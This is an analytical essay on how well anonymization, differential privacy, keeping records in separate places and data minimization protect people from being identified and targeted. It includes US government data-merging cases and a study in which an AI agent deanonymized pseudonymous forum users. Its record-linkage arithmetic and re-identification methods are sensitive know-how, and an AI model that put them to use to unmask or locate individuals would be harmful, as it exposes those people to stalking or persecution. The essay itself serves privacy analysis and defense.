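The claim that removing names protects people is less convincing for location data from brokers. Nicolas Baudoux, a journalist at the Belgian newspaper L'Echo, got two weeks of it free from an American broker and found out where a colleague had been. "Even with that we could identify people," he says in the Committee to Protect Journalists' *How mass surveillance from online advertising puts journalists at risk* (2026). The German reporters who traced people at US military sites also started from a free sample. In both cases, the reporters worked without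 official powers or a secret database. A reporter who knows where a colleague lives can already match that person to a location record, and for strangers a search engine can often supply the missing information. One researcher used taxi drop-off addresses to trace people home from a nightclub, then identified some of them with Google and Facebook.

These cases prove that a determined person can put names to some trails. We can't use them to estimate what share of trails can be named, because the journalists looked for people who would make a good story, not a random sample. That share hardly matters to a stalker with one victim in mind, but it matters a great deal to someone compiling a list of thousands.

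A government can expect to identify a much larger share of people than Krumm did. Its tax records may already link names to both homes and employers, providing the directory that Golle and Partridge thought might not exist. A foreign army may lack such records, but it can attack the house where a phone is kept at night without knowing who lives there.

### What k-anonymity and differential privacy can do

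Sweeney proposed a stricter test for data without names. A table is *k*-anonymous if every record has the same identifying facts as at least *k* − 1 others. To reach *k* = 5, a hospital might replace birth dates with decades and ZIP codes with their first three digits, then delete the records of anyone still in a group smaller than five. But the test doesn't require the members of a group to differ in other facts, such as their diagnoses. If all five men in a group have prostate cancer, an employer who knows that a worker is one of them learns his diagnosis.

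Location trails fail this test badly because every place a person visits helps identify them. In the Nagoya data, about 88% of people shared their home and workplace with at most four others. A publisher who wanted each person to match at least five others would have to blur or delete the records of those 88%, based on home and workplace alone.

Differential privacy doesn't depend on guessing which facts identify people. It limits how much any one person's data can change what an organization publishes. The publisher adds random noise, and the method must satisfy:

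Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

*M* is the publishing method, *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and *S* is any set of possible results. The inequality means that no result can be more than e^*ε* times as likely with a person's data as without it. If *ε* is 0, the results cannot depend on anyone's data. If it is 0.1, a result can be about 11% more likely with a person's data than without it. At 1, it can be about 2.7 times as likely, and at 10, about 22,000 times as likely, which is a very weak guarantee. This protection holds whatever other datasets the attacker has, so it removes the problem of the second dataset.

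Differential privacy works well for totals. Suppose 4,000 passengers used a bus stop last month. Adding or removing one passenger changes the total by one, so with *ε* at 0.1, random noise of about 10 in either direction is enough. That error hardly matters to a transport planner, and the published total reveals very little about whether a particular woman was there.

Noise that barely changes a count of many people can badly distort one person's trail. Mishra and colleagues tested a version in which each position is randomized separately. On a map with *m* squares, the method reports the true square with probability e^*ε* ÷ (e^*ε* + *m* − 1) and otherwise picks another at random. With 40,000 squares and *ε* at 2, it reports the true square about once in 5,400 times. With *ε* at 6, it reports the true square only about once in 100 times, but about 400 times as often as any other given square,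 so a home where someone spends every night stands out.

The experiment confirmed this. With *ε* at 2 or below, the researchers could rarely recover people's homes and workplaces, but the data no longer gave a usable map of the population. At 6 and above, the population map was good, but homes and workplaces could largely be recovered. A different method, which moves each point by a random distance on the scale of a kilometer, also left homes fairly easy to find. The researchers did not test artificial trails generated to resemble real ones, which might do better.

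Better noise could not make the sale of genuine location trails differentially private in any useful sense. Police buy what *Inside Fog Data Science, the Secretive Company Selling Mass Surveillance* (Cyphers, 2022) calls raw location data about individual people. They want a result that depends almost entirely on one person, which a small *ε* rules out. These methods also protect only what an organization releases. If a transit agency publishes noisy totals but keeps the journeys behind them, police with a warrant can still get those journeys, so the agency has to delete them as well.

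### When totals expose a group

Totals without added noise can reveal individuals. About 2,000 of the 100,000 people in the Nagoya data visited a map square where nobody else went, so the count for that square describes a single person. Larger counts can also be risky if a phone company publishes them for every tower throughout the day. *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017) argues that an attacker can rebuild individual trails from such counts, because each person's movements are similar from day to day and different from everyone else's. More than 95% of the phone users in the study had a unique set of five most-visited towers.

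Totals can expose a group even when they reveal nothing about any one person. In November 2017 the fitness app Strava published a world map that combined more than a billion of its users' activities. It showed no names or separate routes, only brighter lines where more people had exercised. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, pointed out that the map showed military bases. In parts of Syria and Afghanistan few local people used Strava, so soldiers jogging around their bases drew bright outlines in otherwise dark areas. That August the Pentagon banned its personnel from using location features on their devices in operational areas.

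Differential privacy would probably not have hidden the bases. Its guarantee weakens as a group grows, from a factor of e^*ε* for one person to e^(50*ε*) for fifty. With *ε* at 0.1, one jogger's data could make a particular version of the map at most 11% more likely, but fifty joggers' data could make it up to 148 times as likely. The method is meant to preserve such patterns, since a planner needs to know that a path is busy. Someone choosing a place to attack may need no other information. The Israeli army's map of which parts of Gaza had emptied was also made from totals.

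## Does keeping records in separate places still protect people?

Keeping records in separate places protects people much less than it did when someone had to join the records by hand. Separation should still help somewhat, because identifying the person in an anonymous record takes a second dataset. But software can now join two files with little effort if they share a few accurate facts about each person, and language models can often find such facts in ordinary writing. The US government has also been removing the rules that kept its own files apart. Courts have blocked some mergers of those files and allowed others.

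### Practical obscurity

American lawyers call the old protection of scattered records "practical obscurity." The Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, when it ruled that the FBI did not have to give journalists a man's criminal record. Courthouses and police stations might well have held the same entries in public files, but the court thought he still had an interest in keeping them scattered, because collecting them would have meant a long search in many places, while getting the FBI's summary took one request.

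The argument for dispersal is that keeping everyone's records in separate places makes them hard to combine. A tax file, a clinic's register and a phone bill each reveal little, so a targeter usually needs several of them. If separate holders keep them, someone has to collect them and decide whether the J. Garcia in one file is the Juan Garcia in another. A detective will do that for one murder suspect, but no agency could do it by hand for forty million people. Dispersal is also easier for record keepers than minimization, since the clinic and the tax office can each keep everything they need.

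The weakness is that the protection consists entirely of cost, so it shrinks as joining records gets cheaper.

### How much evidence does a match need?

Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, two statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, published the standard theory of record linkage in 1969. Their method compares two records field by field and gives each field that agrees a weight:

weight = log2(*m* ÷ *u*)

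Here *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability that it agrees by coincidence when they belong to different people. The value of *m* is below 1 because people move or marry and clerks mistype. The weight is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the records belong to the same person.

Suppose an agency has one record and is looking for the same person in a file on 300 million people. Before it compares anything, the odds that any particular entry is the right one are 1 to 300 million. Since log2(300,000,000) is 28.2, it takes 28.2 bits of evidence to make a match as likely as not. These are plausible values for the United States:

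| Field that agrees | *m* (same person) | *u* (different people) | Weight in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.9 |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1 in 30,000 | 14.8 |
| ZIP code | 0.8 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.0 |

Together the three fields supply 37.7 bits, 9.5 more than necessary. Since 2^9.5 is roughly 700, the odds are about 700 to 1 that the agency has found the right person. Without the birth date it has only 22.9 bits, 5.3 too few, and the odds are about 40 to 1 against. Counting people gives a similar result. Among 300 million people, about 30 strangers will share a person's surname and ZIP code, but the chance that any stranger also shares the birth date is only about one in a thousand.

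Leaving out one field can therefore prevent a match, but only if the rest of the file doesn't make up for it. A first name worth 8 bits would bring the odds back to about 6 to 1 in favor. A Social Security number is nearly enough to establish a match by itself because no two people should have the same one, which is why the 1973 HEW committee worried about it so much.

A wrong entry hinders the agency more than a blank one, because a blank adds no weight while a field that disagrees adds log2((1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *u*)), which is −4.3 bits for the birth date. A mistyped birth date would turn odds of 40 to 1 against a match into about 800 to 1 against, even if the records belonged to the same person.

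The method also makes more mistakes about some people than others. If one person in a hundred has a particular surname, a match on it provides only 6.6 bits, and the odds from all three fields are about 70 to 1 instead of 700 to 1. Simple versions treat the fields as independent, but relatives often share both a surname and a home. A father and son with the same name are easy to confuse unless both files have their birth dates. Even at 700 to 1, an agency that linked a million people would match about 1,400 of them to a stranger's record.

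Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle to linking separate records. Comparing every entry in one file of 300 million with every entry in another would take 90 quadrillion comparisons. If the software compares only people with the same ZIP code, the number falls to about 9 trillion, which one modern server can handle. The software then needs a second pass, grouped by something other than ZIP code, to catch people who have moved.

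This method can't link files that have no fields in common. A forum user's posts, for example, have no column for surname or birth date, even if they reveal a lot about the user.

### What language models can match

Language models can link records kept in separate places by reading what people write. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues tested this on 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an AI agent with web access a description of each person drawn from their posts. The agent correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

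The researchers attribute the change to the lower cost of investigation. The models pick up clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but they take minutes where a person might take hours. This weakens practical obscurity, which protects people by making an investigation laborious even when it is possible.

A separate test, with no web search, measured how well software could match LinkedIn users to their Hacker News accounts as the number of candidate accounts grew. It found 68% of the accounts at 90% precision among 1,000 candidates, and 55% among 89,000. Extrapolating from these results gives 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million, though the last pool is more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. When Rocher and colleagues extrapolated their own scaling law that far, it was typically off by 23 to 33 percentage points. An error of that size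 here would mean that the software could find anywhere from almost none to more than half of the accounts among 100 million candidates.

How much a person has written matters more than how many people they are hidden among, at least in the range the researchers tested. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from a general film forum and one from smaller film forums, and had the software match the profiles by the films they mentioned. At 90% precision, it found 3.1% of the pairs when the two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% when they had ten or more. This is good evidence for minimization because it measures how much extra details help someone link two accounts.

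The results probably overstate how well the method works. The Hacker News users had linked their accounts openly, and two halves of one person's posts resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and say they may have overestimated how many people the software can find. They also tested it on people who had not linked themselves, scientists whose partly redacted interviews Anthropic had published. Of 33 who discussed their past research, the agent named 11. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine correct, but could not confirm them.

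Their most surprising estimate is that even if only one account in 10,000 had a counterpart to find, the software would find 9% of those counterparts, and 90% of the matches it named would be correct. This estimate is shaky because the software could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match, and the test included just 5,000 such people. A list drawn from a whole population would face the same problem.

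The researchers conclude that practical obscurity "no longer holds" for people who post under pseudonyms, and that they should assume an adversary can link their accounts. That seems right for someone who has discussed their job and hobbies under one username for ten years. It is too strong for someone who has revealed only a detail or two, though 3% of a million such people is still 30,000.

Platforms can make matching somewhat harder again. It depends on having tens of thousands of profiles in one index, so Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast outsiders can download user data, detect scraping and restrict bulk exports. Like keeping records in separate places, these measures make the data hard to collect in full, even though the posts stay public. They don't protect against a government that can order the platform to hand over a copy.

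### Merging the US government's files

Government files are much easier to link than forum posts, because they already contain names, birth dates and often Social Security numbers. Law and bureaucratic habit kept these files apart. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, that directed agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records. Agencies had 30 days to drop or change internal guidance that blocked this access. The order also required "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, even where a contractor holds it.

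The government says linking records would reduce fraud and wasted effort. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025) put improper payments at $236 billion in the 2023 fiscal year and attributed duplicated work and undetected overpayments to decades of restricted access. Some links would plainly help, since an agency that compares its payment list with death records can stop paying people who have died. But the $236 billion reflects poor record-keeping as well as fraud, so it does not measure what sharing would save. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued in *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy* that the order was not about efficiency and would serve deportation at the expense of privacy.

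The order ties access to waste, fraud and abuse, and applies only as far as the law allows. A president can cancel guidance but not a statute, so most of the lawsuits have depended on what particular acts of Congress permit. In December 2025, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican from Indiana, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025), which would write the order into law.

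The first big test came when staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Trump set up on his first day back in office, sought Social Security data that included addresses, earnings, employment history and bank details. A federal judge in Baltimore found that unfettered access probably violated the Privacy Act. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the access while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Gives DOGE Access to Social Security Data*. The government had argued that it could not root out fraud if courts denied access to the people whose job was to find it.

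**Tax.** After the Watergate scandal exposed abuses of tax records, Congress prohibited the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from sharing them with other agencies except under strict conditions. One exception, for non-tax criminal investigations, requires investigators to supply the person's address with their request. In July 2025 the IRS began processing requests from ICE for the last known addresses of up to 1.28 million people. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real ZIP code. The IRS had sent ICE 47,289 records by the time a judge blocked the policy.

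The address rule also guards against wrong matches. By the weights above, a request containing only a full name would supply about 18 of the 28.2 bits needed, so any one taxpayer with that name would probably be the wrong person. This seems to have happened. CPA Practice Advisor's *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement* quotes a sworn statement in which an IRS official admitted sharing confidential data when Homeland Security lacked enough information to positively identify specific people.

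On September 8, 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the block. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure broke the law in many ways and automated the review of millions of records without any individual check. When the government complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, she replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

The law protects less than that victory suggests. Earlier in 2026, the same appeals court ruled in another case that tax law probably allows the IRS to disclose an address when ICE sends a complete request, as the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* explains. Under that reading, ICE can get a newer address for someone if it already has an older one. But a federal court in Massachusetts also blocked the sharing, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info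 Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal*. When the First Circuit appeals court in Boston then heard arguments, its judges worried that the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

In December 2025 a federal judge in California, Vince Chhabria, allowed health officials to send ICE some Medicaid details, such as home addresses and birth dates, about immigrants without lawful status in the states that had sued. Officials may not be able to separate these immigrants' records from everyone else's. KFF, a health policy research group, said in an analysis quoted by Fortune (2026) that if officials' data resembled what researchers receive, nobody could identify which people were in the country unlawfully.

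In January 2026 officials sent far more than the judge had allowed. One file, of refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens, and another covered millions of people, many of them in the country legally. It is unclear whether the missing status field caused this. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that Chhabria paused the sharing in late May and that ICE had to delete the files. In July the health agency sent the file of millions again by mistake, and ICE deleted that too. A day later a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had the January copy. An ICE official conceded that it was technically difficult to be sure they had found every version.

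ICE had also passed the data to Palantir, whose ELITE tool maps the addresses of people ICE may deport. Palantir says it has purged the data. When the states asked how the government had verified this, it answered that staff had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and had deleted it from the chat.

Chhabria later told 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his order, Law360 reports in *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data*. He was unsure how the order should apply to people brought to the country as children who have temporary protection from deportation. The government wants data on a much wider group, potentially every immigrant without permanent status.

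**Citizenship.** The government has gone furthest in combining records through SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking people's immigration status. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2026) identified three major changes made in 2025. SAVE now covers citizens born in the United States, draws on Social Security records (including Social Security numbers), and allows bulk searches. Bulk searches let a state check its whole voter roll at once, which removes the per-person effort on which practical obscurity depends.

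On June 22, 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down the new system because it broke legal limits on sharing data. The court explained in July why it would not suspend that order, noting that the government had already conceded that the Social Security Act forbids these disclosures. In its application to the Supreme Court, the Department of Homeland Security (2026) argued first that the voters and privacy advocates who brought the case had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue.

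On September 25 the Supreme Court suspended the lower court's order, with three justices dissenting. The suspension lasts until the appeals end, so the enlarged SAVE can operate in the meantime (U.S. Supreme Court, *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters*, 2026). Voting rights groups fear that the system will disqualify eligible voters (Lotz, *Trump administration can use revamped voter screening tool for now, SCOTUS rules*, 2026). Linking records correctly would not prevent this, because someone who became a citizen years after getting a Social Security number may still be listed as a foreigner in the Social Security file, and a merged system carries that old entry into every check.

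Outsiders can see little of what agencies do with merged files. CyberScoop's *Government data mining has gone too far* describes a paper by Abigail Kunkler of the privacy group EPIC. Kunkler points out that a 2007 law requires agencies to report data mining only when they search for patterns. Searches that start from a named person are exempt, and the law has no penalties. Kunkler also argues that data mining fails against crime because there are too few known cases to learn from. That is a sound objection to predicting who will break the law, but ICE's requests for addresses only require the government to find the right person's entry.

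### What still keeps records apart

A missing field still makes targeting harder when the other fields can't supply enough evidence. Each merger weakens this protection by adding columns. Once two files both contain Social Security numbers, a missing birth date hardly matters for matching them. A missing field can also expose more people. If a file doesn't record who is in the country lawfully, officials who want only some people's records may send everyone's, unless a court or the holder of the file refuses.

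Legal limits on sharing data have worked best where Congress wrote a specific statute, as it did for tax records, and where someone enforced it before the data was shared. They do little to recover data afterward, and copies of the Medicaid file still exist. Keeping records in separate places still helps, for reasons that have little to do with cost, because each holder can object. The states sued the federal government over the Medicaid data and won limits that patients could hardly have won alone. But they had already sent their enrollment records to a federal agency, so they could only sue over what the agency did with them. A state that had kept its records could have forced the government to sue for them.

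Encryption protects records from being merged when the holder has no key. A messaging company that can't read its customers' messages can't add them to a merged database, even if a president orders it to, and the same is true of records that stay on people's own phones. Tax offices and hospitals don't have this option, since they have to read their files to do their work. Scrambling identifiers before sharing them is a weak substitute. If two agencies run Social Security numbers through the same formula, they get the same codes, which can link records as well as the numbers did. Anyone who knows the formula can also recover the numbers by trying all billion possibilities.

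Neither a court ruling nor a careless transfer can add data to the merged file if nobody recorded it. If the bus company never logs journeys, linking its passengers to their tax records reveals nothing about where they go. But the facts most used to link records, such as names, birth dates and addresses, are also the ones tax offices and health insurers need most. Minimization can limit a merged government file to little more than who people are and where they live, but a person's address is often the only information ICE lacks.

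## How much data has to be missing before targeting gets worse?

Much of the detail about each person can be removed before targeting gets noticeably worse. In experiments on film ratings and bank records, researchers discarded about four-fifths of the data and the predictions got only slightly worse. Leaving people out of the data entirely protects them more, though data about their friends, relatives and phone contacts can still expose them. A shortage of known targets seems to reduce accuracy the most, but an agency usually compiles those records itself.

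Missing data can make targeting less accurate without reducing the number of people targeted. An agency that has to produce 10,000 names can still produce them from poor data, but more of the people on the list will be innocent.

### How quickly does extra detail stop helping?

A learning curve plots a system's accuracy against the amount of data it receives. These curves usually rise steeply and then flatten, because later records mostly repeat the information in earlier ones.

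Suppose a woman sleeps at home four nights out of five, and software guesses that her home is wherever her phone spent more than half of the nights on record. If each night is independent of the others, the chance of finding her home is:

| Nights on record | Chance of finding her home |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 9 | 98% |
| 15 | 99.6% |

A broker that deleted everything older than a month would therefore do almost nothing to hide where she lives, but would do more to hide a trip she makes every other Sunday.

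In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020), Biega, Potash and colleagues measured a similar effect in film recommendations. They took about 2,500 people who had each rated at least 45 films, and hid most of the ratings for 30% of them. Software then predicted how those people had rated other films, on a scale from 0.5 to 5. With all the available ratings, the better of two methods had a typical error of 0.82 points. With 15 randomly chosen ratings per person, and so 79% of the data hidden on average, the error was 0.83. With a single rating, it was only 0.88.

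One reason is that people's ratings are similar. Three of the ten possible scores account for 61% of ratings, so software can predict a person's ratings fairly well without any data about them. The software was also trained on the complete records of the other 70% of people. Targeting software has the same advantage if it can learn a pattern from people who hide nothing and apply it to someone who has left only a few records.

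The average loss was small, but some individuals had large losses, and the researchers could only partly explain which ones. In targeting, these might be the people the software wrongly flags.

Keeping only each person's 15 favorite films biased the data and raised the better method's error to 1.00, higher than with one random rating. A location record containing only someone's trips abroad could similarly mislead an analyst.

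In *What Data is Really Necessary?*, Leysen, Favier and Goethals (2025) looked for the smallest set of records that would preserve the quality of recommendations, using three large datasets of people's film and music choices. To keep 98% of the original quality, a simple method needed between 16% and 49% of the records, depending on the dataset, and a stronger one needed between 49% and 67%. To keep the full quality, the stronger method needed at least 97.8%. A company or police force that refuses to accept a 2% loss in quality could therefore argue that nearly all its data is "necessary".

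These methods can help a company decide what to delete, but they also require it to collect the complete history first, because the software compares every smaller version with it. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of minimization techniques, separates methods that cut data on a person's own device from those that cut it after collection. Cutting data after collection leaves people exposed to anyone who gains access to the company's full records before the deletion.

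### Does a smaller dataset protect people?

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024) went further in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* and removed data before training the model. One of their datasets described 11,162 customers in a bank's telemarketing campaign. Software chose which entries to delete for each customer, so it could drop one person's age and another's bank balance. A model trained on 18.75% of the entries lost 2% of its accuracy, and one trained on 6.25% lost 5%.

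Five repetitions of the process, each removing three-quarters of the entries, left datasets that worked about equally well, even though any two had at most about a quarter of their entries in common. Withholding one particular kind of record may therefore not stop a targeter, who may be able to manage with others.

The smaller datasets were also less private than their size suggests. In a test on images of handwritten digits, researchers removed about 80% of the data, and an attacker who had the original images could still match nearly all of them to the reduced versions. Deleting the same columns for everyone did little to prevent such matches, because a few remaining columns could still identify people. Deleting whole records at random reduced the risk in proportion to the share deleted, because an attacker can't match a deleted record.

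Ganesh and colleagues then told the software to prefer deleting the most distinctive columns. This cut the risk of re-identification by more than half with no further loss of accuracy. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies a similar idea to software that looks for unusual events in video. It reduces the footage in different ways, then measures how well one program detects the events in each version and how much another program can infer about the people. The operator can then choose a version that still allows detection but reveals little about the people. This is harder when the intended and unwanted uses need the same facts, as when a health insurer and an immigration agency both want a patient's address.

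None of these experiments involved searching for a few people among millions, where small losses of accuracy matter far more. Two more mistakes per hundred customers may matter little to a bank. Among the 55 million phones in the NSA's SKYNET program, two more false alarms per hundred would add 1.1 million, compared with a total of 4,400 for its best model. Removing detail from the data could therefore ruin a search for rare targets while film recommendations still worked well.

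*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) cites a 2025 securities filing in which Meta listed the "reduced availability of data signals" for its advertising tools as a significant risk to its business. Companies list many risks in such filings, so this is weak evidence of how much accuracy Meta would lose with less data, but it does suggest that its targeting would get worse.

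### How many known targets does a system need?

The SKYNET team cut its false-alarm rate more than twentyfold by adding labeled examples. It started with seven couriers, which is too few even to measure how well a system works. A system that found all seven in a fair test could still miss a third of couriers in general, because one that finds only 65% of them would pass the same test about one time in twenty. With 70 couriers in the test, a system would need to find about 96% of couriers in general to have the same chance of a perfect score.

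Training examples are easier to get when the software looks for ordinary traits. In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (2025), researchers inferred people's age, race and gender from their purchases, and whether they had diabetes or used alcohol, cigarettes or marijuana. Their dataset was small compared with Amazon's own. If a modest group of shoppers willingly shares such a trait, anyone who has that information can look for the same purchase patterns among millions of others.

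### What can other people reveal about someone who shares nothing?

Suppose a share *f* of the population is in a dataset, chosen at random, and a woman isn't. If *d* other people each hold some fact about her, the chance that at least one of them is in the data is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*d*

| Share of the population in the data | 2 people could reveal the fact | 20 people could | 200 people could |
|---|---|---|---|
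| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 10% | 19% | 88% | almost 100% |

Her own decision therefore protects her well if few people know the fact, but poorly if hundreds do. The formula overstates the risk if the people in the data are concentrated in places or families far from hers.

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, benefited from this effect on Facebook. About 270,000 people installed an app that could also read their friends' profiles. Using a version of this formula, Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Detrimental network effects in privacy* that the app would have reached 68 million US profiles, close to the 70.6 million Facebook reported. Someone with 100 friends had a 12% chance of exposure, and someone with 500 had a 48% chance. Limiting everyone to 500 friends would have affected 17% of users but barely changed the total. Blocking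 the app from reading friends' data would have protected users much better.

**Phone calls.** The same team, which includes de Montjoye, studied a month of calls and texts among 1.4 million customers of one phone company. If an agency compromises 1% of phones and sees only those phones' calls, it observes about 2% of the links between people, because each link has two ends. But US intelligence agencies may also collect the records of a suspect's contacts. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the study, found that this extra step raises the share of communications an agency could observe to 46%. On average, the agency could observe 36% of the communications of a person whose own phone was not compromised.

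These figures measure who contacted whom, not what anyone said. The published version estimated that starting from 0.01% of phones, or 140 people, would expose 18.6% of communications. Some people have so many contacts that an agency can reach much of the network through them.

An agency needs the phone company's records for this extra step, because an app alone does not provide enough data. Phone companies can therefore limit the damage by deleting old records, though this helps less than one might hope. With one week of records instead of a month, the 1% of phones still exposed 32% of communications.

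An app can locate people who haven't installed it by detecting their phones nearby through Bluetooth or Wi-Fi and recording where it found them. Houssiau and colleagues estimated that an app on 1% of London's phones could locate 57% of the people there within an hour. In Utah, where people live much farther apart, the figure was 9%. Both estimates extrapolate from about 600 students at one European university in 2014. Many phones now change the identifiers they broadcast, so the real figures today are probably lower.

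A person can't change their relatives. Consumer DNA databases compare long stretches of DNA that two people inherited from a common ancestor. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* describes how these stretches break up over the generations, so their number and length indicate how closely two people are related.

Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018), in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, used data on 1.28 million people to project that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* cites an estimate that a database covering 2% of a population would contain such a relative of nearly everyone. By the formula, a person with 200 such relatives would have a 98% chance of having at least one in the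 database.

Erlich's team also identified an anonymous woman from a public research project. They found two of her distant cousins, traced the cousins' shared ancestors, and searched among hundreds of descendants for a woman of the right age. The identification took a day. CeCe Moore, a genealogist who works on criminal cases, objected in Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans* that the cousins had already compiled part of the family tree, which gave the team a significant head start. Her colleague Ellen Greytak said the gap between a match and an identification was "absolutely massive". Adoptions, aliases and unknown fathers can all defeat a search. DNA searching is thus a serious threat to one person the police badly want to find, but it would be a slow way to compile a list of thousands.

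**Opinions and interests.** *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity* (Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell, 2017) estimated how well a person's posts can be predicted from their friends' posts. It used 30.9 million Twitter posts from 927 people and the 15 accounts that each of them mentioned most. From the friends' posts alone, an ideal program could guess the person's next word at most about 61% of the time. Adding the person's own posts raised this limit only to 64%, so the friends' posts alone gave about 95% of the achievable accuracy.

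That 95% is less alarming than it sounds. Posts by strangers gave 51%, because much of what people write is ordinary English or a reaction to the same news, and friends' posts added only about ten points to that. These figures are theoretical limits on how well a program could guess someone's words, and a program that guesses words may not be able to tell whether the person supports a banned party. The researchers also identified each person's friends from that person's own posts. A platform couldn't do this for someone who had never joined, but it would still know the friends of someone who had deleted an account if it had kept the list.

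### Why one person's sharing cheapens another's privacy

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a data market with an externality, a cost that one person's choice imposes on others. Each user who sells data to a platform also reveals something about other users. Once others have revealed most of what there is to know about a woman, she has less reason to protect the rest and will sell it for less. Her sale in turn reveals more about the others and lowers the price they will accept.

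Suppose a user would want $50 to tell a platform where she works. If her colleagues' phones already reveal it, refusing gains her almost nothing, so she might sell for $1. The platform then pays little for data that people would have paid a lot to keep private, and it collects too much of it.

Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that closing the data market would make people better off under some conditions. Competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, but having an intermediary share data on users' behalf could help. The model assumes that people know what they are selling, which is less true of the real market in phone location data. Even so, it explains why asking each person for consent may not lead to much minimization. Each person can reasonably agree to share, even though they would all be better off if everyone refused.

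### When missing data gives someone away

If few people opt out, opting out is itself informative. *I Prefer Not To Say* (2022) makes this point about insurers that let customers share extra data in return for a personal price. If careless drivers are more likely to refuse, the insurer can raise the price for everyone who refuses. The paper proposes training models to ignore the refusal and use only the data that customers agreed to share. A supervised insurer could do this, but a hostile army has no reason to.

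How strongly opting out suggests that someone is a target depends on how much more often targets opt out than other people do. Suppose a government is looking for 10,000 people in a population of 10 million, so one person in a thousand is a target.

- If 40% of targets and 2% of everyone else keep their phones out of the data, about 2% of those missing are targets. That is 20 times the normal share.
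- If 80% of targets and 60% of everyone else do so, 0.13% of those missing are targets, which is only 1.3 times the normal share.

Even in the first case, 98% of the missing people are innocent, so their absence would be a poor reason to arrest anyone. But software can combine absence with other facts, and SKYNET's analysts were already looking for phones that were often switched off. A missing person stands out less when many others are missing too, so a phone maker protects a dissident better by turning off the advertising ID for everyone than by offering a setting that only dissidents use.

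*A Critical Take on Privacy in a Datafied Society* (2023) argues that if many people become "digital hermits", who avoid all data collection, the rest of the population no longer represents the whole. A model trained only on the remaining people may then make more mistakes when it is later applied to hermits. The paper suggests that companies might do better to collect data more slowly and less visibly, to avoid driving people away.

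### Worse lists or shorter lists?

Suppose an agency has to arrest 10,000 people, and 90% of the names on its list are correct. Privacy rules then remove much of the detail that its software used, and only 60% of the names are correct. If the agency still has to arrest 10,000 people, the number of innocent people on its list rises from 1,000 to 4,000.

Other kinds of missing data reduce the number of people the agency can target. If it has no address for 40% of the 10,000 people on its list and can't find one elsewhere, it can reach only 6,000 of them. If half the population is missing from the data at random and the agency keeps the same cut-off, the software flags about half as many people.

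| What is missing | People the agency can act on | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Detail about behavior, with a fixed quota | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| 40% of addresses | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Half the population, with the same cut-off | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |

The effect of missing data depends first on whether the agency has a quota or a standard of evidence. An agency that won't act below 90% precision has to raise its cut-off when the data gets worse, and will probably end up with a shorter list. An agency with a quota lowers the cut-off, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender. Even missing addresses or people may not help then, since the agency can work further down the list until it fills its quota of 10,000.

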